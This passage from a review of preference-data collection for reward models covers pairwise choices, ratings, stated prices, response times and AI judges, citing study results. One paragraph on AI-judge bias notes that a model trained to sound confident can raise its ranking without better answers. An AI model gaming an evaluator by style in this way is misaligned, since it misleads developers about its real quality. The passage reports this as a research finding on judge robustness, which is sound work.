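3. Both developers give exactly the same answers to every comparison, so any method must pick the same model for both, and it is wrong for one of them.

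The proof assumes that answers contain no noise, so it doesn't rule out learning strength from repeated questions. Whitfill and Slocum object to that method for a separate reason. People will pick a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one nearly 100% of the time, and they will pick correct medical advice over dangerous advice just as often, even though the second difference matters far more. This is a good reason not to equate consistency with importance.

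The result also applies only to comparisons between responses to the same question. The researcher could instead ask the developer which improvement matters more, the medical correction or the better style. This is still a pairwise comparison, but it reveals something about the strength of the developer's preferences. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) points out that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of such improvements determines a person's utilities up to an arbitrary zero point and unit.

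### Choices among three

Pairwise comparisons also can't show whether people who like one item tend to like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution, which allows the utilities of any two items to be correlated. By Thurstone's general law, a win rate depends on both the average difference between two items and their correlation, so a researcher can't separate the two effects. The paper proves that infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit any set of pairwise win rates, but only one fits the choices people make among three items at a time.

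Suppose tuna, fatty tuna and sea urchin are equally popular on average. People then split 50/50 between any two of them, however their tastes for the three are correlated. If those tastes are unrelated, a third of people choose each one when offered all three. But if everyone likes the two kinds of tuna almost equally, half choose sea urchin and a quarter choose each kind of tuna.

This matters when a group can have more than one item. In data on real sushi preferences, the Bradley–Terry model's best menu of two was fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to much the same people. The model trained on choices among three items produced a menu of sea urchin and tuna, which included more people's favourites.

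Learning correlations takes a lot of data, because every pair of items has to appear in many trios. The number of answers needed grows roughly with the square of the number of items, whereas estimating the scores alone takes a number of answers proportional to the number of items.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the models by predicting a person's choice between two items from her ranking of four others. In simulations with equally popular but strongly correlated items, the model trained on choices among three was right 79% of the time, while the same kind of model trained on pairs did no better than chance. The gains on real data were small. On one set of sushi data, accuracy was 68% with trios, 65% with pairs and 66% for the Bradley–Terry model. For jokes and films, the model trained on trios was more accurate than the one trained on pairs but about as accurate as Bradley–Terry. The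 researchers derived the choices from existing ratings and rankings, so the tests don't show how reliably people choose among three items on a screen.

Asking people to choose among three items doesn't solve the 70/30 problem either. The model assumes that preferences follow a bell curve, so within the model the majority always favours the item with the higher average.

### Asking how strong the preference is

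The simplest way to measure preference strength is to add a question, such as whether a preference is slight or clear. This takes one more click, but it brings back the problem of readers using a scale differently. Even if every reader in the 70/30 group answers correctly, the researcher still has to turn the labels into numbers. If "slight" counts as 1, B comes first when "clear" counts as 3, but A comes first when "clear" counts as 2.

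People may also use the labels differently. If a slight preference counts as 1 and a clear one as 3, A comes first once just over one in seven of the majority label their slight preference "clear". This problem is realistic, since the assessors in Carterette and colleagues' study rarely agreed on which preferences were "definite".

Kaufmann and colleagues try to avoid both difficulties by using only the order of the strengths, and only within each person's answers. Their method works as follows:

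1. Sort one annotator's comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest.
2. Give each comparison a gap, which is the reward model's score for the preferred item minus its score for the other one.
3. Train the reward model to make the observed order probable, with larger gaps for stronger preferences. An imaginary comparison with a gap of zero comes last, which pushes all the real gaps above zero.

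If the list has only one comparison, this is the same as fitting a Bradley–Terry model. An annotator who says "clear" too often does no harm as long as her clear preferences are stronger than her slight ones.

The method was tested on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 workers compared answers from language models, with four workers judging each pair. Using stated strength raised the reward model's score on a standard test by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Using agreement among the four workers as the measure of strength raised the score by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry, and matched the Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs.

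The second result is more impressive, but the level of agreement among readers doesn't show how strong their preferences are. In the 70/30 group, readers disagree almost evenly about A and B, so this method would treat the pair as nearly equal even though no reader considers them so. Sorting within each annotator doesn't help with group averages either, because it discards any evidence that one person cares more than another. Both versions are better suited to learning a taste that people share.

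### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum propose measuring the strength of a preference in money. Unlike points on a rating scale, $5 is five times as much as $1 for everyone. Five labellers compared responses to the same question and said how much of a fixed budget they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. The researchers collected over 25,000 judgements, and the labellers reported that each took about 6–10% longer than a simple choice.

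In the most direct test, labellers judged two models that differed on only three questions. They gave choices and prices for each question, then said which model they preferred overall. A method that used the prices identified the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for a method that used only the choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 of 401 cases, and the method that used prices was right in 92% of these.

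The benefit was less clear when Whitfill and Slocum trained a full language model. The version trained with prices produced the preferred response 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the version trained without them. When they weighted each case by its price, the figures were 57% and 53%. The version trained with prices did worse on differences of style (56% against 67%), as one would expect if it gave priority to the differences people cared about most. In a standard test against GPT-4, it won 5.9% of its contests and the other version won 3.8%, which is about 55% more wins but a gain of only about 2 percentage points.

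The main weakness is that nobody paid, so people could name any figure. Prices are also open to the distortions that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in their experiments with bets. Even real payments would depend on wealth, since a rich reader may offer $20 for a small improvement and a poor reader $2 for a large one.

Whitfill and Slocum also divide each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, so that everyone's prices are equally spread out. This is reasonable when the labellers stand in for a single developer, as in their theory. But if the aim is a group average, this scaling removes real differences in how much people care along with differences in how they use the scale, and the researcher can't tell the two apart from the prices alone.

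### Timing the answer

People usually decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response times may reveal strength without an extra question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use the drift-diffusion model of how people choose. As someone thinks, evidence builds up in favour of one option or the other, with random fluctuations. Its average speed, u, is the difference between the options' utilities. She decides when the evidence reaches a barrier of a on one side or −a on the other, so a high barrier represents caution. The log odds of picking the better option are 2au, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If a choice counts as 1 for one option and −1 for the other, then

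u / a = average choice / average decision time.

Timing helps most with easy pairs. If the barrier is 1 and u is 1.5, the person picks the better option 95% of the time and takes 0.60 seconds on average. If u is 3, she picks it 99.8% of the time and takes 0.33 seconds. Her choices are nearly the same in both cases, but her average time falls by almost half. For hard pairs, choices already provide a good deal of information, and timing may not improve the estimates.

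Li and colleagues ran simulations based on three datasets, each with 31 to 42 people choosing between snacks or other foods. For the same total response time, combining choices with response times identified each person's favourite more reliably than using choices alone. But the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, whereas real participants can get distracted. The researchers accept that the method needs people to stay focused, which is hard to ensure online.

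Real response times have had mixed results. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) reports that they improved predictions in an experiment on payments at different dates. It also notes that researchers can often recover response times from the time stamps that many older experiments recorded. But on MultiPref, Kaufmann and colleagues found that response times did not help, even when they sorted the times separately for each annotator. They suggest that the times were uninformative because annotators also had to state their strength of preference and give reasons.

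Response times could in principle solve the 70/30 problem. Dividing the group's average choice by its average time doesn't work, because A still comes out ahead whenever it has more votes. But *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that a more complex method converges on the true average as the data grow, even when the answers are anonymous. The proof assumes that everyone has the same barrier, and the estimate of that barrier converges slowly.

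People probably differ in caution, and this affects the two methods in opposite ways. Suppose two readers have the same preference, but one has half the other's barrier. Her log odds are half as large, so repeated questions make her preference look half as strong. Her ratio of choice to time is twice as large, so response times make it look twice as strong. A researcher who has both measures for each reader can cancel out the barrier:

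u = √(½ × log odds × average choice / average decision time).

Li and colleagues included an estimator of this kind in their simulations, and it did well less consistently than the simple ratio. But they ranked items for one person at a time, and a person's barrier doesn't change her own ranking. The correction would matter more for group averages, although it assumes that the random fluctuations in evidence are equally large for everyone.

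## How preference data for AI training are collected

Developers who train reward models mostly ask people to choose between two responses, even though such choices reveal little about how strongly they prefer one response. The practice predates chatbots, and researchers first used it to train simulated robots and game-playing programs because people found comparing easier than scoring.

### Why reward learning settled on comparisons

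A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Programming a reward is easy for winning at Pong but hard for doing a graceful backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead had people watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips and pick the clip they preferred from each pair. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model to these choices, and trained the system to earn high rewards from that model. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices, made in less than an hour.

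The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The worse clip then has at least a 5% chance of being chosen, however bad it is, so one careless click can't distort the scores much.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, though the paper gives no figures for this. The researchers also tested both formats, using a program that knew the true rewards in place of people. On the robot tasks, the system learned much better from the program's choices than from its exact scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better. Because the program made no errors, the test shows that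 comparisons can be easier for a machine to learn from, but not whether people make fewer mistakes with them.

Each choice took people only three to five seconds. Responses from a language model take much longer to read, so OpenAI changed the task when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt "in order to speed up comparison collection".

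A labeller who ranks nine responses reads nine texts and produces 36 pairwise comparisons. Collecting those comparisons separately would mean showing her 72 texts, counting repeats. But the 36 results from a ranking aren't independent. Nine items have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, whereas 36 independent comparisons could carry up to 36 bits. In "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the reward model overfitted when all the comparisons were shuffled into one dataset, meaning that it learned quirks of the training data that didn't carry over to new responses. Processing all the comparisons from one prompt together solved this.

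The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and labellers made mistakes independently, that would mean each labeller was right about 84% of the time. The labellers also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions, such as whether a response contained made-up facts, but the reward model was fitted only to the rankings.

### What developers collect now

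Choosing between two responses is still the usual way to collect preference data. Liu and colleagues describe it as typical in their 2026 survey, and explain that comparing two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one. That is a good reason to prefer comparisons to written examples, but it doesn't show that comparisons are better than ratings. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) also describes comparisons as central to collecting preferences, but describes single scores as particularly important when the score needs an absolute meaning, as in marking a student's work.

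*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a typical entry in a preference dataset as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Most datasets don't record why the annotator preferred one response to the other. The reward model has to infer the reason, and may learn to favour long responses when annotators were rewarding accurate ones.

Some datasets record more than which response an annotator prefers. Annotators may also say how much better it is, rate several qualities separately, explain their choice in writing, or mark the passages they liked and disliked. These examples come from published research, and companies' private data may differ.

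### Ratings and choices for the same responses

HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset from Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA in 2024, allowed the first close comparison of reward models trained on direct ratings with those trained on pairwise comparisons. Annotators rated two responses to the same prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and explained why. They could reject both responses as invalid, but couldn't call them equal, because the researchers wanted them to look closely for differences.

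The two formats mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. When annotators strongly preferred one response, its helpfulness rating was three or four points higher 93% of the time. Agreement was much higher than Bansal and colleagues found with different people using each format. But the annotators here chose just after rating, so the 0.90 probably overstates how well separately collected ratings and choices would agree.

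The choices did add some detail, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues also report that in early experiments, preferences calculated from the ratings were less useful for training a Bradley–Terry reward model than directly stated preferences.

Agreement between annotators is harder to interpret. The raw preferences had a kappa of 0.49, which rose to 0.84 after the researchers kept only the three most similar answers for each pair and discarded pairs where even those were far apart. Dropping pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.88, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness ratings. But keeping the most similar answers would raise agreement even if people had answered at random, and the pairs with no overall preference were probably among the hardest, so the 0.88 is weak evidence that people choose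 more consistently than they rate.

Wang and colleagues tried three formulas for the penalty that is minimised when training the reward model on the choices. In these formulas, "gap" is the model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other, σ is the logistic curve, and "strength" is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better.

- Direction only: −log σ(gap)
- Margin: −log σ(gap − strength)
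- Weighted: −strength × log σ(gap)

The margin formula pushes the model towards larger gaps for stronger preferences. The weighted formula counts a "much better" answer three times. If readers in the earlier 70/30 group made no mistakes and used these labels, the weighted formula would put novel B first, because 30% of readers with a weight of 3 outweigh 70% with a weight of 1. This result requires keeping each person's answer separate, but Wang and colleagues averaged the answers for each pair before training.

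They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to give the better of two responses a higher score.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices, direction only | 91.5 |
| Choices, margin | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices, direction only | 92.7 |
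| Helpfulness ratings, then choices, weighted | 93.7 |

With this many tasks, a score near 93 has a standard error of about half a point, so the difference between helpfulness ratings and weighted choices could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if the training uses everything the annotators recorded. Ignoring the strength of the choices lowered the score by about a point. Combining both formats gave the best result, and a further adjustment to the model raised it to 94.1. But adding choices without their strength to a model already trained on ratings didn't help.

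The two kinds of reward model also produce different scores. A model trained on ratings usually gives scores between 0 and 4 (the researchers subtracted one from the original 1–5 scale), where 4 means "perfectly helpful". The best model trained on choices gave the test responses scores from about −34 to 3, which are only meaningful relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. A developer who wants to discard every response below a fixed standard therefore needs ratings.

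### When reading takes most of the time

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025), four annotators read pairs of long responses to difficult questions about documents such as news articles and research papers. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked boxes to explain why, and then chose the better response and gave a brief reason.

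Choosing between two texts, highlighting passages and ticking boxes took 455 seconds per pair on average, compared with 419 for a choice alone. The researchers excluded unusually long or short times to reduce the effect of breaks. Annotators produced about ten highlighted passages and 40 ticked boxes per pair. They could not have added all of these in the extra 36 seconds after a normal comparison, so they must have done much of the work while reading or spent less time on the final choice. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that people already reason about particular passages when they compare long texts, so recording those reasons adds little work.

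We can work out when a richer answer is worth the time. Suppose a judgement takes T seconds and carries I bits, and an extra question adds t seconds and i bits. The interface then collects more information per second if

i / I > t / T.

For the long responses, highlighting added 36 seconds to the 419 seconds already spent, so the highlights only had to add 9% more information to justify the extra time. For Christiano and colleagues' video clips, where each choice took about four seconds, an extra 36 seconds would have had to add nine times as much information as the choice. Researchers can therefore often justify asking for both a choice and ratings with long texts, but they have to be more selective with short clips or familiar films.

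The extra answers also have to be useful. Annotators agreed moderately on which response was better (a kappa of 0.47), but hardly at all on which passages to mark. They may not have disagreed about the passages, since nobody had to mark every good or bad one, and one annotator might have accepted another's marks. Still, one person's highlights are a very incomplete record of what people in general want changed.

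CH-Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each response, fixing one disliked passage at a time. They trained the model to prefer each new version to the one before, and compared it with a model trained on the annotators' choices between the original responses. Four people judged the results. The model trained on rewrites scored 1,634 on the Elo scale, against 1,465 for the model trained on choices, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap was 4 to 247 points, so the true win rate could be between just over 50% and 81%.

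The rewrites provided 1,303 training pairs, compared with 277 from the choices, but the number of pairs wasn't the main reason for the difference. With the number cut to match, the model trained on rewrites still scored 1,620. The rewriting itself may explain some of the gain, because it produced better responses for the model to learn from. The researchers didn't try having an AI system mark the passages instead of people, so we can't tell how much the human highlights contributed. They also used a small language model, and the method may help larger ones less.

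### AI judges in place of people

Having a language model judge the responses is a cheaper way to save reading time. Developers now use AI judges to train and evaluate other models. The judge can score one response at a time or choose between two, and researchers have tested both formats against human labels.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) used two sets of response pairs. The first set contained ordinary responses from language models. Each pair in the second had one response that followed the instructions and one that looked impressive but didn't. The table shows how often the judge's verdict matched the human label.

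| AI judge | Ordinary pairs, choices | Ordinary pairs, scores | Misleading pairs, choices | Misleading pairs, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 52% | 36% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 62% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 55% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 52% | 86% | 88% |

Pairwise choices matched human judgments better than direct scores did on ordinary pairs, but direct scores did better on misleading pairs. When asked to choose, GPT-3.5 got only 36% of the misleading pairs right, which is worse than chance. This is a response bias, so asking the same judge more often wouldn't help.

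Part of the reversal may come from how the researchers calculated the scores. On the ordinary pairs, they used the judge's rating directly, so two responses could easily tie. On the misleading pairs, they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. This finer scale produces fewer ties, which gave scoring an advantage it lacked on the ordinary pairs.

Jeong and colleagues think that an AI judge comparing two responses focuses on superficial differences, such as tone and length. This is almost the opposite of what Hsee found with people, who relied more on a dictionary's cover when they saw the dictionary alone than when they compared it with another. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts, the AI judge accurately described the weaknesses of the worse response but still chose it.

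To solve this, the researchers had the judge analyse each response separately before comparing them. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on misleading pairs from 36% to 54%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 68% to 78%. GPT-4o improved by less than a percentage point. On ordinary pairs, the results stayed within about three points of plain comparison. Song and colleagues' human translators also agreed most when they saw two translations together but assessed each separately.

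### When should a judge call a tie?

Two later studies seem to support opposite formats. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four AI judges from the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers took responses that followed a set of formatting instructions and rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without breaking the instructions. The judges were told to consider only the formatting, so the original and the rewrite should have tied. When rating them separately, the judges gave both the same score between 85% and 93% of the time, but they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

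In another experiment, Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of ordinary responses and rewrote whichever one the judge had rejected. The judge then switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when choosing between the two, and 9% when scoring them. Larger judges were no more resistant than smaller ones. A developer could exploit this by training a model to sound confident, which would raise its ranking without improving its answers.

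This experiment measures how often the verdict changed, not how often it was wrong. The language model that did the rewriting may have improved some of the responses, in which case switching was correct. A judge that rarely distinguishes between responses will also rarely switch, so a low switching rate can indicate either insensitivity or resistance to style.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that ratings' insensitivity to differences between responses was a serious problem. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different scores, and about two thirds of the pairs tied. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, but only 0.27 within a prompt. The overall correlation was higher because most of the variation in both sets of scores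 was between prompts, so it largely reflected agreement about which prompts had poor responses from every model. GPT-5 picked the best of the four responses 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

Landesberg then compared the formats on 7,000 pairs.

| GPT-5's task | Ties | Correct when not tied | Correct, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each response | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% |
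| Choose between two | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having fewer ties. If the scores had tied as rarely as the choices, with the same accuracy on pairs that didn't tie, they would have reached about 74%. When GPT-5's scores tied but the reference scores differed, it nearly always picked a winner if asked to choose, and was right 79% of the time. It could therefore detect many differences that its scores didn't show.

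These figures depend on the reference scores, which Landesberg took as given and which may not be human judgements. Also, 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, which made choosing between responses look better overall. Landesberg warns that the gains did not appear in every stricter test with four responses and a limited budget.

The two studies disagree partly because a tie was the right answer in one and usually wrong in the other. A judge that must choose between responses that differ only in style will tend to choose by style, but a judge that gives both responses an 80 when one is slightly better has missed a difference in quality. The tie rate alone doesn't show which mistake the judge is making, so a developer who expects many near-equal responses should check a sample by hand before choosing a format.

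### The cost of comparing pairs

AI judges are fast, but comparing every pair still becomes expensive as the number of responses grows. Many researchers also show each pair in both orders to offset any preference for a position, so ten responses take 90 comparisons instead of 45. This precaution matters more with AI judges than with people. Wang and colleagues found that their human annotators favoured the second response by about five percentage points, and they cite position effects of 25% to 75% in earlier work with GPT-4 and Claude.

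A developer can avoid most of the comparisons by using sparse random pairs or Swiss pairing. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) uses a procedure that needs fewer than seven judgements per document. For 100 documents, that means fewer than 700 judgements instead of 4,950, not counting any repeated in the opposite order. Jeong and colleagues' method can also save work, because the judge can reuse its analysis of a response in every comparison that includes it.

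Another option is to show the judge all the responses at once. Yu and colleagues consider pairwise comparison too computationally demanding for ranking many responses, especially if the judge reasons at length about each pair. Their model reads a whole group of responses along with a written principle, such as "favour concise answers", then scores and ranks them. Training penalizes the model more for reversing two responses with true scores of 5 and 2 than two with scores of 2 and 1, whereas Kendall's tau would count both mistakes equally.

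The standard reward model avoids the problem by using comparisons only for training. It then scores each response separately, which takes about as much computation as a language model needs to generate one token (a word or part of a word). Wang and colleagues also trained models to pick the better of two responses. The best of these scored 90.0 on RewardBench, below every model in the table above, and they could need hundreds of tokens per comparison if their output included reasons.

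A developer can also score everything first and make comparisons only where the scores are too close together. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Introspective X Training* to label the quality of training documents. An AI judge normally rated each document on five qualities. For one curated dataset, where such scores tend to bunch together, they also tried comparing each document with seven others and fitting a Bradley–Terry model. This takes 3.5 comparisons per document, since each comparison covers two. The language model trained with these labels averaged 46.1 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 45.4 using the original scores and 43.7 with no labels. A 0.7-point gain on one dataset is weak evidence, but the approach is sensible because it uses comparisons only where scores separate the items least well.
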